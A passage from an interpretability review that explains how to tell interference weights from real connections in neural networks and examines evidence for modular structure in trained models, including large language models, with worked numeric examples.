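Features can also overlap for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental interference, in which unrelated features share dimensions to save space, from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related. It illustrates structural interference with a drawing, rather than a trained network, that puts heads and tails at opposite ends of one axis, and rock, paper and scissors at the corners of a triangle.

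In the 3,200 toy models they did train, the features were independent of each other but still fell into groups, each of which used its own dimensions and interfered very little with the others. Since the features were independent, these groups can't reflect related meanings. Someone who found such a group in a real network would need evidence from the data, such as how often its features occur together, before calling it a family of concepts.

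### Strong links between unlike things

Units can be related in meaning in several ways, and these don't all predict the same kind of connection. In InceptionV1, a wheel detector and a car detector respond to different things, but the weight between them is strong because wheels are evidence of cars. Ding and colleagues' measure, which captures how often two units respond together, would probably count these detectors as similar, since photographs of cars usually show wheels. Two units can score highly on it because they detect the same thing, because one detects a part of what the other detects, or because the things they detect tend to appear in the same scene.

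When related concepts are alternatives, the units for them inhibit each other. Heads and tails are closely related, but a coin never shows both, so a network that has to choose between them benefits from a negative link. InceptionV1's pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other, as do Compass units for east and west. A negative weight therefore doesn't mean that two concepts are unrelated, and a search for only positive weights would miss these connections.

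The Shifters fit neither pattern, because their strongest connections go to headings slightly to one side of their own. Closeness in meaning can predict a strong connection, but the computation determines the connection's sign and which of several related units it reaches.

### Transformers

The evidence that similar units tend to be connected comes mainly from recurrent networks with at most 1,000 units. The evidence from layered image classifiers comes from selected circuits and one small network that had to specialize. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on the neurons of a transformer.

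The overlap between related words suggests that transformers might, to some extent, connect units with related meanings. If one neuron adds to the residual stream along the "December" direction and a later neuron reads along the "Christmas" direction, the virtual weight between them is positive. But it could be an interference weight, which exists only because of where the network stores the two words. We can't tell from Prieto and colleagues' model whether it is, because that model stores words but has no later neurons that use them.

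*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how strongly the parts of a transformer are coupled. Most pairs of neurons are coupled about as strongly as chance would produce, but a few are connected by strong "wires". The map does not show whether coupled neurons respond to similar things. If similarity of meaning does predict connection between these neurons, the effect is probably concentrated in the wires.

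The closest result for transformers is Im and colleagues' finding about weights between words, whose meanings are known in advance. To compare two neurons, researchers would first have to measure what each one responds to, and a polysemantic neuron may resemble another in only one of its meanings.

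## Does a large weight show a real relation?

The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" is hard to interpret because the words are related and also share space. Unrelated features show more clearly how sharing space affects the weights.

Take the earlier example of five unrelated features stored in two dimensions at 72-degree steps. The network's only task is to output each feature unchanged, so it needs a weight of 1 from each feature to its own output and 0 to the other four. The virtual weights it actually has are the products of the feature directions:

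| From feature 1 to | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the task needs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual virtual weight | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |

The other four features have the same pattern, so 20 of the 25 weights are interference weights. Someone reading this graph would conclude that feature 1 strongly inhibits features 3 and 4. InceptionV1's pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads really do inhibit each other, but a reader can't distinguish that kind of inhibition from interference by the value −0.81 alone.

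The weight of −0.81 from feature 1 to output 3 usually has no effect, because when only feature 1 is present, the bias of −0.31 already keeps output 3 at 0. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the weight lowers output 3 from 0.69 to 0, much further from the right answer. The weight helps only when features 1, 2 and 4 are present without feature 3. Features 2 and 4 each add 0.31 to output 3, so without the weight the network would output 0.31 for the absent feature. This case requires three features at once, so when features are rare, the weight adds far more error than it removes.

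An interference weight can be as large as a real one. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a network that has to double two features but can store them in only one dimension. It stores one as positive values and the other as negative values, so a single weight of 2 doubles both. The virtual weight from each feature to its own output is 2, and the interference weight to the other feature's output is −2.

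In another of their toy models, the features form two sets that never occur together. The weights between the sets vary more than the weights within them, and some are very large and negative. This is probably because overlap between two features causes little error if they never occur together. If so, some of the largest virtual weights in a real network connect units that never interact.

### Comparing two training runs

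One way to tell the two kinds of weight apart is to retrain the network from a different random start. The task is the same in both runs, so the weights it needs should reappear, while interference weights depend on where each run happens to store its features.

Olah and colleagues compared the weights from two training runs with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature present 2% of the time. The weights the task needs were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights in one run did not predict those in the other. After longer training, the needed weights matched perfectly across runs, while the interference weights became more regular but still differed.

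A reader could find most of the real weights in this model by ignoring the small ones, but real weights are harder to find in language models. In an earlier study of a one-layer language model, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and its real and interference weights overlapped in size. To reproduce the overlap, Olah and colleagues built a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which each output depends on a random selection of inputs. Its real and interference weights had similar sizes, but the researchers couldn't preserve all the behavior they wanted when they trained the model to the end. They ask readers to treat the whole note as early results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

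Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence of a real relation than the toy models suggest. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong (2026) reports that two small language models share interference patterns that make no intuitive sense. Interventions based on these patterns predictably changed the behavior of much larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Some interference therefore recurs across networks, perhaps because similar training data lead networks to fit features into shared space in similar ways.

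### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A more direct test is to measure what each weight does. Turner, Wu and Batson did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 neurons, and 2.9 million parameters in total. They trained it on English text and computer code.

They replaced the neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and calculated the virtual weights between tokens, text positions, features and possible next tokens. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters, because each pair of units has its own weight. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model gives exactly the same output as the original.

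They then measured two properties. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output, for better or worse. For a weight that leads directly to a possible next token, it is approximately

effectiveness = ½ × weight² × average of (sender's activation² × p × (1 − p))

where p is the probability the model gives that token. A change matters most when the model is undecided about the token and hardly at all when the token is out of the question. Suppose two weights have the same sender, with an activation of 1. The first has a size of 3 and leads to a token with a probability of 0.0001, so its effectiveness is about 0.00045. The second has a size of 1 and leads to a token with a probability of 0.2, so its effectiveness is 0.08. The smaller weight is nearly 180 times as effective.

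Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. A weight is helpful if the loss rises without it and harmful if the loss falls. If the weight adds an amount c to the score of a next token, then removing it changes the loss by

ln(1 − p × (1 − e^−c)), plus c if that token is the right one

With c = 1 and p = 0.2, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 when the token is wrong and raises it by 0.865 when the token is right. Keeping the weight therefore lowers the average loss if the token is right more than 13.5% of the time.

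The researchers estimated the effectiveness of every virtual weight using about 537 million tokens of text. Helpfulness takes much more computation to measure for weights that don't lead directly to a next token, so they measured it for samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

### "IN" and "utions"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The weight connects two tokens, whose meanings are known, so a badly learned feature can't be the explanation.

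The model still gets the right answer, "E", because it adds up the scores from three routes. The direct route from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention route to "ely" and the neuron route to "ATION". But all three give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest total.

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the others near the top are also plausible endings in capital letters. The weight to "utions" is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective ones.

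Some large weights are informative. For example, one transcoder feature in the same model responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights lead to the full stop used in East Asian writing and to the character codes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European". Sorting these weights by effectiveness rather than by size changes the list very little.

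Sorting by effectiveness doesn't remove all the interference either. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights lead to Arabic letters. Sorting moves these down the list but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones near the top.

A third feature is active mainly on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions cancel almost exactly, leaving a roughly constant amount. The most useful weights are negative ones from spaces and other blank tokens. Attention supplies the information that the surrounding text is code, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to blanks that aren't line breaks. A reader who looked only at the largest weights would wrongly conclude that the feature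 measures how far into the text a token is.

### How many weights are left

The researchers sampled 1,111 weights across the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training pushes strongly to correct harmful weights that often change the output, and only weakly to correct those that rarely do.

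If ineffective weights do little, most of them should be removable. The team removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The complete model's loss was 3.38 nats (the usual unit of loss for language models), while giving every token equal probability would produce a loss of 8.32.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss, in nats |
|---|---|
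| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every level. But the 15% that remain are still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number, made the model much worse.

Better filtering is unlikely to solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Tens of percent remained when only statistically clear cases were counted, which means tens of millions of helpful weights in a one-layer model.

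Most of these weights help very little. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. The first figure is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters. This figure also assumes that the effects of removing weights add up, which they may not.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of units is the main obstacle. A rule such as "a token that ends a word leads to a token that begins one" would be a single connection between two groups of tokens, but takes thousands of weights when every token is a separate unit. Their model also has some polysemantic transcoder features and probably polysemantic attention heads. Its loss was still falling when training stopped. A fully trained model might have less interference, as the first toy model did in its real weights, but nobody has tested this for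 their model.

Individual raw weights also differ in how much they affect the loss. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's sparse models had many weights whose removal changed the loss by 0.0001 or more, while the dense models had hardly any. Weights with effects this large were the easiest to describe.

### Descriptions from unusually large weights

The best evidence that a large weight shows a real relation comes from WeightLens, the method Golimblevskaia and colleagues used to describe transcoder features from their weights. WeightLens relies on how far a weight stands out from the others, which is a stricter condition than being large.

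For each feature, WeightLens calculates the virtual weight from every token in the vocabulary and keeps the outliers as candidates. A token is an outlier if its weight is at least 4.5 standard deviations from the average in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, or at least 4 in GPT-2 Small. The method also finds earlier features whose weights are at least 3 standard deviations from the average and adds the tokens in their descriptions to the candidates. Finally, it checks each candidate by giving the model that token by itself.

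On about 250 features per layer of Gemma, the WeightLens descriptions were generally better than a language model's on two measures. One was whether someone could use the description to write text that activates the feature, and the other was whether the feature responds more to text that fits the description than to other text. The WeightLens descriptions did worse on a third measure, whether the feature responds only to what the description covers.

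A large weight can be noise or a connection the model uses, and the last step of the method, running the model, is needed to tell which. For example, the tokens with the strongest weights to a late Gemma feature for the word "all" are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to "all" and don't activate the feature. The feature also has an extremely strong weight from an earlier feature, whose own strongest tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". When the researchers traced the model's processing of "The team completed all", this earlier feature was the second-largest contributor, just behind the word "all" itself.

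The test also rejects some connections that may be real. One feature responds to plotting code written with matplotlib, a Python library, and has a strong weight from an earlier feature for words like "plots" and "plotted". The relation makes sense, but WeightLens leaves these words out because they don't activate the matplotlib feature by themselves. It keeps "receptor", which does. The relation may depend on other words being present, but the weights alone can't show this.

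WeightLens found a description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. In Gemma and Llama it did worst in the middle layers, where many features respond only to particular contexts. Descriptions based on activations were also poor for the features that WeightLens couldn't describe, so the problem isn't only with the weights.

This evidence suggests that an exceptionally strong weight is a good place to start looking. The accuracy of the descriptions is weaker evidence of how often an untested outlier is real, because the method discards the ones that fail. There is no comparable way to confirm a connection from a single token for features that depend on context, which are the majority in Gemma and Llama.

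### Weighting by use

Another approach keeps all the virtual weights but adjusts each one for how the two features it connects behave on real text. Two features that are never active together can't influence each other, however large the weight between them.

Expected residual attribution, or ERA, is the average contribution that a sender makes to a receiver while the receiver is active:

ERA = virtual weight × average of (sender's activation where the receiver is active, and 0 elsewhere)

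Dunefsky and colleagues used it in their work on transcoders. The Anthropic team that developed attribution graphs added a second version, target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, which gives more importance to the places where the receiver is strongly active, since weak activations are often polysemantic:

TWERA = virtual weight × average of (sender's activation × receiver's activation) / average of receiver's activation

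Suppose the virtual weight is 2 and the text has ten tokens. On one token the sender's activation is 3 and the receiver's is 4, on another both activations are 1, and on the remaining eight the receiver's activation is 0. ERA is 2 × (3 + 1) / 10 = 0.8. TWERA is 2 × (3 × 4 + 1 × 1) / (4 + 1) = 5.2. A virtual weight of 6 between features that are never active together gives 0 on both measures.

These adjustments help find related features. One feature in the 18-layer model made the model more likely to name a game, but many of its largest virtual weights went to features with no clear connection to games. Sorting its connections by TWERA instead brought up many more related features.

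But the adjustment can also make weak connections look strong. If a virtual weight is only 0.05 and the second factor in TWERA is 100, the result is 5, almost the same as in the example above. The two features might be active together because both respond to something earlier in the network, while barely influencing each other. The Anthropic team found many tiny virtual weights with large TWERA values. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that the result then depends on the text used to calculate it, not only on the network.

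Both measures also handle inhibition badly. If a sender always switches a receiver off, the two are never active together, so ERA and TWERA are 0 even though the connection works. Turner and colleagues avoid this by calculating what the receiver's activation would have been without the weight. They found that effectiveness is otherwise quite similar to these older measures, and they recommend developing approximations that take little compute, like ERA and TWERA, for large models.

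Work on splitting weights into parts uses the same idea. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) scores the connection between two weight components by multiplying how much they are active together by how well the output direction of one matches the input direction of the other. It then ranks possible connections by score for further study.

Overlap that matters in use can be helpful. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) combine the overlap of features with how often and how strongly they are active. They distinguish interference that improves a feature's value from interference that distorts it, and weak, frequent interference from strong, rare interference. In their experiments, some types of sparse autoencoder reduced overlap specifically among features that are active together, while others kept overlaps that helped. The overlap between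 "Christmas" and "December" is an example of helpful overlap.

Training can also identify which weights matter. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the harder toy model but kept the matrix that compresses the features fixed. They trained a score for each virtual weight by repeatedly keeping a random number of the highest-scoring weights, removing the others and adjusting the scores to lower the loss. These scores identified the real weights much better than size, ERA, TWERA or how often the features were active together. Keeping only the best weights gave a lower loss than the complete model, as one would expect if the rest included harmful interference. So far this has been shown only in a toy model with about 16,000 virtual weights.

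### Reading a graph off the weights

A reader can treat the strongest connections in a weight graph as candidates for real relations, but should check each one that an explanation depends on. The check that takes the least computation is whether the two units are ever active together. The next is whether removing the connection changes the output, and the one that takes the most computation is whether removing it makes predictions worse on a large amount of text. The reader should also add up the other paths between the same units, because these can cancel a large weight, as the path through attention did for the position weights in the line-break feature.

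Nobody can do this for every connection in a large model. With 10 million features there are 100 trillion pairs, and Olah and colleagues expect models will eventually need billions of features. One practical solution is to study only the features that are active on a narrow task. The Anthropic team kept the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense as steps in addition. For example, features for particular last digits led to features for the last digit of the answer. Restricting the task removes many connections between features that are never active together, without requiring a score for each weight, but the resulting graph covers only that task.

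Someone who wants to understand what a network has learned can leave out its interference weights, because they add nothing useful to its predictions. They may still be needed to explain why the network made a particular mistake, since they are part of the computation that produced the output. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail.

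They think interference is probably safe to ignore when checking whether a model has dangerous aims, but they aren't fully convinced. Gong's results are a reason for caution, because someone could use interference patterns from small models to change a larger model's behavior without seeing its weights.

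## Do trained networks divide into modules with distinct functions?

A large model has too many connections for a person to check one by one, but a person might still be able to understand it at a coarser scale. If its neurons fell into a few dozen groups, each with its own function and few connections to the others, a graph of the groups would be small enough to follow. A connection could then be meaningful because of the group it belongs to.

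Researchers use the word "module" in two ways. A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network. A functional module is a group of neurons that serves the same tasks. Researchers can find structural modules from the weights alone, but to find functional modules they have to run the network and see what its parts contribute. A network could have one kind of module without the other.

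### Scoring a division of the network

Take four neurons, P, Q, R and S. A weight of 3 joins P to Q, another weight of 3 joins R to S, and a weight of 1 joins Q to R. The obvious division puts P with Q and R with S. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, scored divisions like this one with the normalized cut:

normalized cut = sum over the groups of (strength of the connections that leave the group / total strength of the group's neurons)

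A neuron's strength is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. P has a strength of 3 and Q has a strength of 4, for a total of 7. The only connection leaving their group has a weight of 1, so the group contributes 1/7. R and S also contribute 1/7, so the normalized cut is 2/7, or about 0.29. Splitting off P by itself gives 3/3 + 3/11, or about 1.27. Grouping P with R and Q with S cuts every connection and gives 2, the highest possible value for two groups. A low value means a clean division, and a network with a clean division is clusterable.

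A real network can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so Filan and colleagues used a shortcut called spectral clustering. To form two groups, it gives each neuron a position on a line. The average position of a neuron's neighbors, weighted by connection strength, must be the same fraction of the neuron's own position for every neuron. For the four neurons, the positions 1, 0.75, −0.75 and −1 meet this condition with a fraction of 0.75. P is at 1, and its only neighbor, Q, is at 0.75. Q's neighbors average (3 × 1 + 1 × (−0.75)) / 4 = 0.5625, which is 0.75 times Q's own position.

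Putting every neuron in the same place also satisfies the rule, with a fraction of 1, but does not separate them, so the method uses the next-largest fraction. This places strongly joined neurons near each other, and a standard clustering program then groups P with Q and R with S. To find more than two groups, the method gives each neuron several coordinates instead of one.

The method ignores the signs of the weights, so it treats two neurons that strongly inhibit each other as closely connected. It also uses no data, so it can't identify what any group of neurons does.

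### Trained networks and shuffled copies

Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and divided each network into 12 groups of neurons. They measured the division by its normalized cut, which adds up the share of each group's connection strength that leads outside the group. Before training, it was between 10.2 and 10.4 out of a possible 12, or about 86% per group on average. After training, it was lower than that in nearly all the networks.

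When a few weights are large and most are near zero, some groups form by chance. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and clustered 50 such copies. If the trained network has a lower cut than its shuffled copies, training has arranged the weights into groups.

An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), gives the most detailed figures. The researchers used four groups and 320 shuffled copies, and trained ten networks for each row below. In the last phase of training, they pruned the networks by gradually removing 90% of the weights. They trained half of the networks with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training.

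| Training pictures | Dropout | Normalized cut, trained networks | Normalized cut, shuffled copies | Networks that beat all their shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Small photographs | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
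| Small photographs | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Networks with random starting weights scored between 2.3 and 2.45, so most of the improvement comes from pruning, which the shuffled copies share. The arrangement of the weights adds a smaller improvement, which dropout increases. This is surprising, because one might expect neurons to spread their weights over many inputs when any input may be dropped. Even in the best row, about 43% of a group's connection strength leads outside the group, and the researchers describe the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

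They also trained networks on pictures of random noise with random labels. Networks that couldn't learn the labels divided no more cleanly than their shuffled copies. But when they made the task small enough to memorize, all ten networks trained without dropout divided more cleanly than their shuffled copies, with an average cut of 1.88 against 2.01. These networks were about as clusterable as those trained on pictures of clothing without dropout.

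Structural groups therefore seem to form when a network learns something, even from noise pictures, which contain no sleeves or collars for a group to represent. So a clean division is weak evidence that the groups correspond to anything a person would recognize.

Larger image networks gave mixed results. In a small convolutional network, pruning lowered the cut but didn't make the network more clusterable than its shuffled copies. A larger one, trained on small photographs, was usually more clusterable than its copies only if it had both dropout and pruning. Filan and colleagues tested six published networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and each was more clusterable than about 99% of its shuffled copies. One of them, Inception-V3, also had a low cut in absolute terms, probably because its designers built it with parallel branches.

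One experiment tested whether separate tasks produce separate groups of neurons, using pictures of two digits side by side. In one version the digits were the same. In the other they were chosen separately, and the right answer was the last digit of their sum. A network can compute the sum by recognizing each digit with different neurons and then combining the results. The experiment modestly supported the idea. Networks that learned sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies than networks that saw matching digits, but their normalized cuts were no lower.

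### Training a network to form groups

If ordinary training produces only weak groups, a designer can reward stronger ones. Filan and colleagues did this with the fraction from spectral clustering, which is close to 1 when a network is easy to divide. In the four-neuron example the fraction is 0.75, and raising the weight between Q and R from 1 to 3 lowers it to 0.5 and raises the normalized cut to 2/3. Training can increase the fraction while it reduces the loss. This takes a lot of computation for large networks, so the researchers tried it on networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The networks became more clusterable and lost little accuracy.

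Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, took their idea from the brain, where a long connection costs more energy and space than a short one. Neurons in an ordinary network have no location. The new method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each neuron a place on a plane and adds a cost to the loss:

cost of a connection = its length × the size of its weight

The penalty on a weight of 0.5 is 0.05 over a distance of 0.1 and 1 over a distance of 2, so training shrinks long connections much faster than short ones. Occasionally, the method also swaps two neurons in the same layer if this shortens their connections. The swap doesn't change the output, and it helps because gradient descent alone can leave in place long connections that the network already relies on.

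The resulting networks are simple enough to read from a drawing. In one test, a network had to calculate two formulas, one using only the second and fourth inputs and the other only the first and third. It split into two separate parts, one for each formula. Another network had to calculate

√((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²)

In one of the network's layers, only one neuron remained active, and its activation closely followed the quantity under the square root. A person could have guessed that the network needed to compute this quantity as an intermediate step, and the drawing showed where it did so.

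In other cases the groups were easy to see but did not have different functions. A network that added numbers on a 59-hour clock, so that 58 + 2 gives 1, formed three parallel branches. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, a larger drop than would be expected if each branch handled separate questions. Liu and colleagues think that all three compute the same answer and correct one another's errors, as in a vote.

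Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. On three formula tasks the errors stayed small but grew by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11. All these networks were tiny, and most took minutes to train on a laptop processor. The evidence that these networks are easier to interpret is mostly visual. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the length penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and adds methods for finding the groups and working out what each does.

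### Isolating the weights for one task

Finding functional modules requires a different method, because a group of neurons can serve one task without being strongly connected to each other. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for groups of weights rather than neurons, since two tasks can use the same neuron through different weights.

Researchers trained a network on a whole problem and froze its weights. They then trained a mask, a set of on-off switches with one for each weight, on just one part of the problem. Each switch that stays on adds a small penalty, so the mask tends to keep only the weights needed for that part.

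Csordás and colleagues proposed that a modular network should use different weights for different jobs and reuse the same weights when a job recurs. To test the first property, they trained a network to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. The masks for adding and multiplying shared weights mainly in the input and output layers, and overlapped less in the hidden layers. With the mask for one operation in place, an ordinary layered network tended to perform that operation even when the input specified the other, so it had specialized to some extent.

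To test whether networks reuse weights, the researchers trained a network to take four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. A single adding mechanism could compute both sums. They gave the layered network one pair of numbers at a time so that it could use the same weights for both. The table shows the network's accuracy on each sum with different sets of weights.

| Weights in use | Layered network: *a* + *b* | Layered network: *c* + *d* | Recurrent network: *a* + *b* | Recurrent network: *c* + *d* |
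|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only those the mask kept for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those the mask kept for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned the same function, addition, twice, with almost entirely separate weights. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether tasks share weights depends more on which inputs and outputs they use than on what the tasks are.

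The last row is the most convincing part of the experiment because removing some of the weights makes the network fail at one sum but not the other. Showing that some weights are enough for a sum doesn't prove that the network normally uses them, since a mask can find a working subnetwork even among random weights.

The researchers also found weights in image classifiers that mattered for a single class, and removing them greatly reduced accuracy on that class. On language tasks, they found weights that handled particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules applied to the other combinations. A network can therefore be highly specialized without being divided the way a programmer would divide it.

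### Four kinds of task in large language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for functional modules in language models. Studies of the human brain have found partly separate networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people. The researchers tested whether six language models, with between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters, have a similar division. They used 46 tasks: eight in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning.

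Each task consists of pairs of questions that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". For each neuron, the researchers calculated

score = (activation on the original question − activation on the altered one) × effect of the neuron's activation on the model's preference for the right answer

If a neuron has an activation of 2 on the original question and 0.5 on the altered one, and each extra unit of activation raises the preference by 0.4, its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron scores 0 if it responds the same way to both questions or if its activation doesn't affect the answer.

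For each task, the researchers kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap of two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When they sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

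These figures show only a partial division into modules. If two tasks have 2,000 neurons each, an overlap of 12.9% means they share about 460, so a task does not share most of its neurons with a typical task in the same domain. Even an overlap of 3.0% is far above chance, since two random lists of this size would overlap by about 0.05%.

The division is also clear only among the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Specialized neurons seem to exist alongside a much larger population that many tasks share.

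### Removing a domain's neurons

Overlap alone doesn't show that the neurons matter, so Han and colleagues disabled the top neurons for one task and tested the model on another. They did this by replacing each neuron's activation with the value it would have had on the altered version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when the domains differed.

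This replacement removes information and also gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also tried setting the neurons to their average activations, which is closer to removing them. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Misleading values: same domain | Misleading values: other domains | Average values: same domain | Average values: other domains |
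|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The pattern holds, but with average values the losses are much smaller, especially for physical and social reasoning. The models can mostly do those tasks without the neurons that scored highest, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information. Across all six models, the difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

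Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so the groups might reflect vocabulary instead of reasoning. In one of two tests of this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that can do most of the language tasks but fails at the reasoning tasks. Language separated from reasoning, but the three kinds of reasoning did not clearly separate from one another. The tasks and the scoring method therefore don't produce the four groups by themselves. But this result is weaker evidence on whether vocabulary explains the groups, because GPT-2 differs from the other models in size and training as well as in reasoning ability.

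In the other, more direct test, the researchers grouped the tasks by how similar their questions were, using four standard measures of similarity in wording or meaning. The best of these groupings scored 0.39 for agreement with the four domains, compared with 0.78 for grouping by neurons. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their questions would predict.

These tests don't rule out that some neurons are shared because the answers have a similar form. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, and based their comparisons of meaning on the questions. Some of the neurons shared in arithmetic may help the model produce a number, whatever its value. Csordás and colleagues' finding that sharing follows inputs and outputs is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

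### Why another study found no such division

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) reported a less tidy result for three Llama-family models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The paper uses "module" to mean a whole weight matrix, such as the one that computes the queries in one layer.

They started with 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT 3.5 list the skills that each question requires. For each set they pruned the model and recorded how much of each matrix survived. The link between a set of questions and a matrix is

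link = (1 − change in accuracy after pruning) × share of the matrix's weights that survived

If pruning changed accuracy by 0.1 and 80% of the matrix survived, the link is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Combining these links with the lists of skills shows how strongly each skill depends on each matrix. Two matrices are close if they support the same skills, and two skills are close if they depend on the same matrices.

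Matrices formed communities, each with its own mix of skills. But the communities of skills had no statistical relation to the usual cognitive categories, such as memory, language and social cognition. Bhandari and colleagues also retrained only the matrices associated with a given set of skills. This changed the weights more than retraining the same number of randomly chosen matrices, but it did not clearly improve accuracy, and retraining every matrix worked best.

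The two studies can both be right. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, where different domains mostly use different neurons. A matrix in one of those layers contains weights for neurons from several domains, so treating the matrix as one unit would mix the domains together.

The methods also select different things. Han and colleagues' pairs of questions cancel out abilities both versions need, such as reading English or following the format, and leave the neurons that distinguish one answer from the other. Pruning keeps everything that helps with a set of questions, including these shared abilities. Bhandari and colleagues' categories are also less distinct, because a single exam question can require memory, language and planning at once, and because a language model assigned the skills. Their result is good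 evidence against dividing a model into modules by weight matrix, but weak evidence about whether its neurons form modules.

Some methods can't show whether a network divides into modules because they produce separate modules by design. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the neurons of Qwen2.5 models and a collection of texts into paired groups, so that the neurons in each group are highly active on its texts. They assign every neuron to exactly one group and favor groups of similar size. The groups may usefully summarize each neuron's main role, but the method would return separate groups even if every neuron served many functions.

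### Do structural and functional modules coincide?

If the neurons that serve a task are also strongly connected to each other, researchers could find functional modules by examining the weights. They have tested this by building structural modules and looking for functions in them, testing the groups that clustering finds, and looking for functional groups in networks with short connections.

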